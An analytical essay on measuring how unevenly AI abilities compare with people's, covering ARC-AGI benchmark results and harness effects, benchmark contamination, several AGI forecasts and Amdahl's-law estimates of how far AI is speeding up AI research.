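A strong general factor across models is compatible with any gap between models and people. Suppose three successive models have z-scores of 1, 2 and 3 in mathematics. Here are three ways their memory might improve over the same period:

| Memory improves | z-scores in memory | J of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as mathematics | −3, −2, −1 | 2, 2, 2 |
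| Half as fast | −3, −2.5, −2 | 2, 2.25, 2.5 |
| Twice as fast | −3, −1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1 |

In all three cases the two skills correlate perfectly, and one factor explains 100% of the variance. But the models' unevenness stays the same in the first case, grows in the second and shrinks in the third. The calculation gives the same result each time because it first rescales each test's scores by the models' own average and spread, which removes any information about how far the models are from people.

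The general factor doesn't reflect skills that every model lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. If all the models in an analysis score zero on a test, their scores can't correlate with anything, and researchers have to leave the test out. The general factor therefore summarises the skills at which some models are already better than others, and these are not the skills most likely to delay human-level AI.

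### Three generations of ARC puzzles

Predictions that a particular gap will stay open have often been wrong. Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention answering questions, writing programs or doing mathematics, because nobody extrapolating from the AI of 2016 would have thought of them.

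The ARC-AGI benchmarks are useful for tracking how gaps close because every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

| Version | What the solver has to do | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 64.2% on average within three attempts | About 20%, by the winner of a 2020 contest | 98%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 |
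| 2 (March 2025) | The same, but with several rules to combine or apply in order | At least two people solved every task | 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 | 33.6%, by Gemini 3 Flash Preview by March 2026 |
| 3 (March 2026) | Discover the rules and the aim of a game without instructions | About 48% on average, by OpenAI's estimate | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

The later score for version 2, from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), came from a model that cost $0.23 per task. It is a lower bound on what AI could do by then, not the highest score. The first version remained difficult for AI for about five years, and the third for less than six months.

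Version 3 has a completely new format, in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar objects so that wide reading should give a player no advantage. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private and run only by the organisers, and another 55 are for a competition.

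The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level that an AI completes, the organisers divide the human number of moves by the AI's number and square the result, with no extra credit for beating people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%. An AI could score about 62.7% by solving every level with 26% more moves than a person, or by solving fewer levels very efficiently, so that score doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games.

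People don't average 100% either. The common claim that humans can solve all the games means that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the standard for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. Players who take more moves than that lose points, and players who give up get nothing for the level. This is how the average tester could score about 48%, as OpenAI estimates. Even Astra's lower score would be higher than that, although OpenAI's estimate is for the public games and Astra's score is for the semi-private ones.

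### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The developer or user can also choose how much the model reasons before it acts.

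| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% without any extra reasoning, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Keeping track of the game mattered much more than reasoning more about each move. On the games that both set-ups solved, the Provider Adapter runs also used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and took less than a third of the time.

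Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard results with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into its notes, where it remains available on the next move.

The weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference between the scores comes from the system around the model. A human player remembers what happened a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison of how well people and models can learn a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

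Comparing scores from the two different harnesses is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* finds that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, took Astra's 99.9% from one harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the other. In the Standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

ARC Prize also tried a third set-up in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools and no notepad, so these results don't show how the model compares with people. The models were also at a disadvantage, because they received each screen as text while people saw a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on these games depends on perception, not planning.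 If so, low scores on a test meant to measure reasoning partly reflected the difficulty of reading a grid of numbers.

Despite its advantage in moves, Astra cost more per game than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

### Closing a test without closing the skill

A developer can raise a model's score by improving the skill a test measures or by training the model on problems very similar to the test's. ARC Prize thinks developers did the latter with versions 1 and 2 of its test, intentionally or not. According to its paper, a model could invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and the developer could then train it on the successful solutions. After millions of rounds, few of the real puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model, even though their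 answers had stayed secret.

The paper's main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The testers didn't mention ARC or explain the colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses. It had evidently seen many such puzzles. This doesn't prove that having seen them explains its score, since a person who had practised would also know the code.

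Two other comparisons suggest the same thing. Eight systems reported scores on both the public and the semi-private tasks of version 1, and all scored lower on the semi-private ones, by 5 to 38 percentage points. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes this to harder tasks, but familiarity with the public ones could have the same effect. When version 2 came out, o3 scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The new puzzles are harder for people too, taking about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds, but a person who could solve half of the old ones would surely solve more than a few of the new ones.

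Astra's success on version 3 is harder to explain in this way. The semi-private games are secret, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on many invented games. If it didn't, the result is strong evidence that AI can quickly learn a small, well-defined world. It would still be weak evidence that AI can learn how an office works, because a program can check whether a player has won a game but can't check much office work so easily.

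### Perfect scores and the jaggedness index

The fall in J from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro looks like direct evidence that AI is becoming smoother. But J depends on test scores, and test scores have a maximum. The highest z-score that a test allows is

maximum z = (perfect score − human mean) / human standard deviation

For AIME 2025, this is (15 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 2.50. For ARC-AGI-1, it is (100 − 64.2) / 22.8, or 1.57. A model that gets everything right on both tests has a J of half the difference, about 0.47. Any two models with perfect scores would get this J, even if only one of them could also prove new theorems.

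This limit had already affected the comparison between the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro's z-score on the puzzles was 1.49 higher than its predecessor's. To improve by the same amount in mathematics, it would have needed to score 18.4 on a test with a maximum of 15. Given its result on the puzzles, even a perfect mathematics score would have produced a J of only 1.01, so J was certain to fall from 1.50 however much the new model had improved at mathematics.

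The rise in the puzzle score is also doubtful evidence, because ARC Prize suspects that developers cover ARC-AGI-1, among other tests, too thoroughly in training. Gemini 3 Pro may have become better at visual reasoning or only at ARC puzzles.

Harder tests would help, but they bring back the problem of the human baseline. Nearly every adult would score zero on research-level mathematics, so the human standard deviation would be close to zero and the z-score would be meaningless. Equal steps on a test also may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in score can correspond to a huge gain in capability, or the reverse.

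### Tests that start where models fail

Benchmark designers look for things that models can't do, because a test that the best model already passes is of little use to researchers and attracts little attention. Benchmarks are therefore not a random sample of human skills. Suppose a model is average overall, with skills spread around the human mean by one standard deviation. If designers test only the weakest tenth of its skills, it will average about 1.75 standard deviations below the human mean. Anyone who saw only those tests would conclude that the model was far below human level.

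Task selection also affects human scores. ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks that at least two people had solved. This was sensible, since some of the other tasks might have been unclear or impossible, but it guaranteed that people as a group would score 100%. A test made only of tasks that models can do and most people can't would make AI look just as superior.

The same process can also make progress look faster than it is. A useful benchmark needs clear instructions and a reliable way to score answers, which also make it easy to train a model on similar tasks. So when designers turn a weakness into a test a computer can check, they give developers what they need to raise the score. The same skill may improve much more slowly on tasks without clear instructions or reliable scoring, such as finding out what a new colleague wants.

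Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to how many skills developers could cover in training, as long as they have enough data, computing power and money. If so, AI's weaknesses would disappear roughly in the order they became worth fixing. A system trained this way could reach the average person's level in most skills without ever becoming good at learning skills it hadn't been trained on.

The opening scores of successive benchmarks also can't show whether that ability is improving. ARC Prize is considering topics for its next tests, including open-ended innovation. If it again chooses tasks that people can do and the best models can't, the first scores will be close to zero, however much the gap has narrowed.

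## What forecasts say about which abilities arrive first

If AI's weaknesses disappear in roughly the order they become worth fixing, someone who guessed that order could describe the first AGI years in advance. Most AGI forecasts give only a date, but a few also cover what AI will be good and bad at along the way, and some of these are old enough to check.

### Short tasks before long ones

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed measuring progress towards AGI in terms of a "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at sitting exams, writing short articles and doing most of the tasks in office jobs. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a start-up or mastering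 a new field. A one-year AGI would beat them at practically everything, because people can usually divide longer projects into smaller parts.

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He expected long tasks to come last because even people find it hard to stay coherent over time, and because a model's situation looks less like its training as a task goes on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power, and each attempt takes longer.

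He predicted that the first AGI to reach a given task length would be far better than every human at tasks a hundred times shorter. The first eight-hour AGI would therefore be far better than everyone at five-minute tasks.

METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks, so it doesn't measure t. Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take people 16 hours. This result doesn't make it a 16-hour AGI, which would have to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking.

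Ngo also listed ten things that AI would probably do by the end of 2025 and four that the best people would still do better. Two sources from around that deadline help to check his forecasts. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast from December 2025, Legg described what AI still couldn't do. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor scored other people's forecasts for the same year.

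| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Did it come true? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI understands its own situation as well as a person does | Partly | Models could say what they were, but late-2025 models often didn't notice what they were bad at |
| Writes better practical plans than any one person, averaged over many fields | Probably | In September 2025 the best model tested matched or beat professionals on almost half of GDPval's tasks |
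| Reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | Unclear | In METR's 2026 tests, models were worse than people at a related task, grading philosophical arguments |
| Designs, writes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Partly | Late-2025 models wrote working code but couldn't reliably build a small chess trainer |
| Beats anyone at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | No | Legg said AI was still poor at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram |
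| Writes award-winning stories and publishable books | Unclear | The answer depends on the award and the publisher |
| Makes coherent five-minute films | Probably not | Video models made short clips, which people had to join together |
| Passes the 2023 tests of whether AI could copy itself and survive unaided | Probably | Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks |
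| 5% of American adults report repeated romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 1% a strong attachment | Unclear | Only a survey that asks about both could settle this |
| AI systems cooperate without training to do so | Unclear | Developers often tell agents to work together, so it is hard to say what counts |
| People still write the best novels | Probably | Most of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, some of which require prize-winning writing, remained undone |
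| People are still better at following a plan for several days | Yes | The same five-hour horizon |
| People still make the best scientific breakthroughs | Yes | Taylor records that a prediction of an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 failed |
| People are still better at manual work | Yes | Robots managed 12% of household tasks |

The four limits held up better than the ten predictions of success. Similarly, most of the forecasts Taylor checked had overestimated AI. She warns that people who publish short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

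Ngo was more accurate about AI's average ability than about its weakest abilities. The prediction about practical plans concerns an average over many fields, so a model can do well even if it is poor in some of them. The prediction about office work is stricter because it covers *any* ten-minute task, so one simple failure refutes it.

His limit on science may already be out of date. Less than a year after his deadline, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, while robots were still poor at housework.

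### Superhuman at mathematics, uncertain with a model kit

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made a similar forecast in 2023, but based it on the data AI learns from. In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, he extrapolated trends in computing power, data and test scores to describe a typical large model of 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at designing proteins.

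Steinhardt thought models and people would have different strengths because evolution shaped people while internet data shapes models. By the time models match people at understanding video, he wrote, they will probably be superhuman at many other tasks. Developers might also train them on unfamiliar material such as telescope images, genomes and network traffic. A 2030 model could then understand stars and genes much better than people do but still struggle with basic physical tasks.

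He expected this model to process words about five times as fast as a person, with a range from half as fast to twenty times as fast. But he warned against picturing it as a "sped-up human", because it would still fail at some tasks that people find easy. He guessed, very roughly, that it could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it.

He was least confident about physical skills, because data from the physical world is expensive to collect and evolution has made people good at movement. He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose AI model could assemble a detailed scale replica of a Ferrari without help.

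AI's mathematical ability has so far arrived earlier than forecast. Steinhardt expected the 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems, and Astra's results suggest that AI may have reached that level by 2026. He also quoted a median forecast of 2028 for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Other forecasters were even further off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), specialists in its 2022 tournament gave that result an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%.

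His guess about independence is harder to score because he didn't say how often the model would succeed. Sixteen hours is two working days, so Mythos may already be close on software tasks if a 50% success rate is enough. At an 80% success rate, its horizon is only about three hours.

### From coder to researcher to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a more specific order. A superhuman coder comes first, able to do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher, which also has to choose good experiments and interpret them, comes next, followed by superintelligence. Each system would speed up work on the next.

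At the first step, AI would be superhuman at one valuable skill, coding, and might still be worse than ordinary people at many others. In 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, ran a forecasting model with his own best estimates. Taylor gives the results as May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. The automated coder would therefore arrive about three years before AI was superhuman at nearly everything.

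AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. The group thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. It had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and its largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

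These grades come from the people who made the forecast, and they mostly measure speed. They provide little evidence about the order of the three milestones, since even the first hasn't been reached.

The group's current forecasting model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", a slightly less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August update gives a simple way to estimate the date from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers' work. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

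months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is difficult to measure. Anthropic's staff survey suggested an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would leave nine months. With Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from a METR study, and his five-month doubling time, it would take almost four years.

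The next milestone after the automated coder is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two milestones may depend on research judgment. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, mentions early results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research judgment on tasks with checkable answers. If this result holds more widely, AI could reach expert level in coding and research at nearly the same time. METR's finding that AI designed no useful new tests suggests that the result doesn't yet extend to open-ended research. Halstead also thinks that progress in coding might slow if AI's honesty and judgment don't keep pace with its technical skill.

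### Typical thinking before exceptional thinking

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind divides AGI into two stages. "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new physical theories and great symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives the first stage a 50% chance by 2028 and expects the second three to six years later. By contrast, in the 1970 forecast attributed to Minsky, a machine would go from the level of an average person to that of a genius in only a few months.

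Legg's test for minimal AGI is a strict version of the floor rule. The system first attempts thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team then spends a month or two looking for anything else that people can typically do and the system can't, and may examine the system's inner workings.

In 2025 Legg named continual learning and visual reasoning as two of the main obstacles. For example, a model might misjudge which of two cars in a photograph was larger because the larger one was further away. He saw no fundamental barrier to fixing such problems but described a long tail of them. While developers worked through them, he expected AI to reach professional level and beyond in programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

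Minimal AGI would therefore match a typical person only in its weakest skills. Some exceptional abilities are arriving before minimal AGI, since Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems but forgets what it learned when a session ends. The time between Legg's two stages depends on the exceptional human abilities that are hardest for AI to match, which may not include mathematics.

### How the definition changes the date

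Comparing forecasts for different definitions of AGI can also show whether forecasters expect some skills to arrive before others. If they expected every skill to reach the human level at about the same time, the choice of skills in the definition would hardly affect the dates they forecast.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about two thresholds. One is "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass four tests: a typed conversation in which it passes for a person, a set of sentences that require common sense, a school mathematics exam, and a video game that it has to learn from the screen. An older version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, describes these tests.

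The question about the "first general AI system" sets harder tests. Manifold's prediction-market copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, specifies a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine. According to Longterm Wiki, the other tests cover robotics, expert knowledge and programming. The robotics test is Steinhardt's model Ferrari task.

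The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves out physical work but sets a very high standard for everything else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which includes physical tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI only for cognitive tasks.

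| Threshold | Wording | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human" | About 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | "can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" | Legg, December 2025 | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, HLMI | "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task" | Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 | 2030 |
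| Metaculus, first general AI system | Harder tests, "all completable by at least some humans" | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

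The two Metaculus dates are about three years apart, and physical skill probably accounts for much of the gap. A year earlier, in October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) showed medians of October 2027 and June 2033, a gap of more than five and a half years. The first date has hardly moved since then, while the second is now two and a half years earlier, so forecasters expect the harder abilities to follow the easier ones more closely than they did then.

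A third Metaculus forecast puts superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, superintelligence would follow in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI system. Some forecasters may expect superintelligence to come before an AI that can build a model car. But only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from different groups need not be consistent with each other.

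Some gaps between dates reflect different standards rather than uneven abilities. A system with a jaggedness index of zero that improved equally fast at everything would still reach the level of the median person before the 90th percentile of professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's date is late partly because of this higher standard and the limit on cost.

The choice of respondents may matter even more. The AI Futures Project and AI Impacts both ask about machines that are better than people at every task, but their dates are 17 years apart. Physical work and the timing of the surveys explain part of the gap, but the respondents also differed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Futures Project's respondents as, roughly, junior AI professionals who worry about catastrophe. The AI Impacts respondents were researchers who had all published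 at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

Respondents can also give very different answers to similar questions. The AI Impacts survey separately asked when machines would be able to fully take over every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median answer for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a consistent picture of the future.

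The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. AI Impacts asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, while Kokotajlo's group now assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date applies only if most of its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. When the other 20% is included, AGI becomes more likely than not by about 2057, assuming the probability rises evenly between the panel's median of 2050 and its 75% date of 2065.

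Two answers from the same panel make a better comparison. Its experts expect AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, 20 years before their date for AGI. The gap partly reflects the much higher standard for AGI, not just uneven abilities. Still, these experts evidently expect AI to do a full day's programming long before it can do every kind of office work. They may be too cautious about both dates. In spring 2026 they predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at year-end would be 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

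### When to extrapolate

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued in March 2025 that past progress is a good guide for forecasting abilities AI already has to some degree. When AI can't do a task at all, there is no trend to extend, so Erdil recommends estimating the task's inherent difficulty from how much computing power the brain uses for it, how much training data exists and how many resources it takes to check an attempt.

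Erdil's main complaint is that people who extrapolate tend to imagine a better version of current AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write down the procedure in advance. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before language models began to write essays and programs. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years, using figures for the tasks that existing kinds of AI could take over. Erdil considered this a reasonable estimate for better language models, but not for AI with entirely new abilities.

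Forecasts for 2025 mostly fit his distinction. According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster was accurate about most benchmarks related to AI research, where models already had some skill. But the tournament forecasts of Olympiad mathematics were badly wrong, even though AI had already begun to acquire that skill.

Forecasts based on the brain are much vaguer. Erdil thinks AI lacks a learning method as good as the brain's, and he estimates that evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find that method. Developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far, and he expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the 15 to 19 tenfold increases left before the upper limit. If success is equally likely at each increase, the chance of finding the method by 2030 is 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in his model, getting about a 10% chance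 of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse learning method with more computing power.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that each step is equally likely to succeed, and there is little evidence for that assumption. The calculation also doesn't show which missing ability will come first. Erdil bases the order on his version of Moravec's paradox, which implies that scientific reasoning will come before physical skill.

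By his argument, extrapolation is a reasonable way to date the automated coder, because AI already writes a lot of code and its progress is measurable, but it works poorly for lasting memory or skilled household robots. Under a strict definition, AGI arrives only when the last missing ability does, so its date depends on the abilities that are hardest to predict from trends.

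## How remaining weaknesses affect the speed of progress to superintelligence

AI companies can use AI to build better AI while it still lacks some abilities. If AI's present strengths are enough to speed up research greatly, the missing abilities might soon follow, and an intelligence explosion could begin before any system met the floor rule for AGI. But if one weak skill holds back the whole research process, AI could be superhuman at programming for years without setting off an intelligence explosion.

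### The work that stays slow

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same formula applies to research:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster AI does it. People do the rest at their usual pace. If a project takes people 100 days and AI takes over 90 days of that work at 50 times the speed, AI's part takes 1.8 days. People still need 10 days for their part, so the whole project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times as fast.

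| Share of work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast at what it does well, reducing the share of work it can't do matters more than any further gain in speed. If people still had to do 10% of the work, making AI infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 8.5 times to 10 times. Halving people's share to 5%, without making AI faster, would raise it to 14.5 times.

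This makes some predictions harder to meet than they sound. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, The Decoder reports, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Even with unlimited computing power, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

The formula also assumes that the human part stays the same size, but AI can make it larger. If an engineer spends 10% of the week on code review and AI makes the team produce eight times as much code, reviewing all of it takes 80% of the week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, which called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

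Amdahl's law accounts for delays but not mistakes. In Coey's ten-step job, one step that succeeded only half the time cut the AI's success rate from about 90% to 46%. How much this matters depends on when someone notices the failure. If a test exposes it immediately, the AI can repeat the weak step, which takes two attempts on average, and 91% of jobs still succeed. If the failure shows only at the end, the AI has to run the whole job about 2.2 times for each success. If nobody notices, more than half of the finished jobs are wrong and later work builds on them. In AI research, a program crash is obvious immediately, but a badly chosen research question may go unnoticed for months.

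### What the companies report

Most of the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

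In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the estimate were right, and AI were 50 times as fast as people at its part of the work, that part would be about 77% of the work by Amdahl's law.

Anthropic has stronger evidence for tasks with a fixed goal. It tests each new model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

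Anthropic tested research judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This suggests that AI's judgment is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better than people's, because Anthropic chose only moments when the person had made a mistake and an AI judged the results.

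In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because if AI took over 26% of the work completely and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with the work people lead.

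In the same month, OpenAI said in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

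The share of tasks that need human help means little unless we also know how long the help takes. If tasks would take a person six hours each and the AI needs 30 minutes of help on half of them, the average task takes 15 minutes of human time, so one person can get through 24 times as many as they could alone. If the help takes three hours, one person can get through only four times as many.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find coding agents worth using. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on them rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show what the agents discovered.

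### Two papers that their judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently tested agents on work that went beyond fixed-goal tasks. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

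Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished early with more than half of their model credit unspent, and both papers broke the conference's length rules.

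The agents submitted their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never told them that a draft was good enough, and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In this case AI was better at finding faults in research than at deciding what to do about them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't show that an agent is worse than the average researcher, let alone the average adult. OpenAI has since released Astra, which may do better. But METR found in November that AI designed no useful new tests, which suggests that open-ended research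 was still a weakness.

### Ways around a weak skill

AI might compensate for poor research judgment by trying far more ideas than a person could. If one idea in 20 works, trying 50 gives a 92% chance of at least one success. Coey points out that AI's best performance matters most when a single success is enough and checking takes little effort, as with a mathematical proof.

In one experiment, Anthropic tested this approach on the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,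 and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

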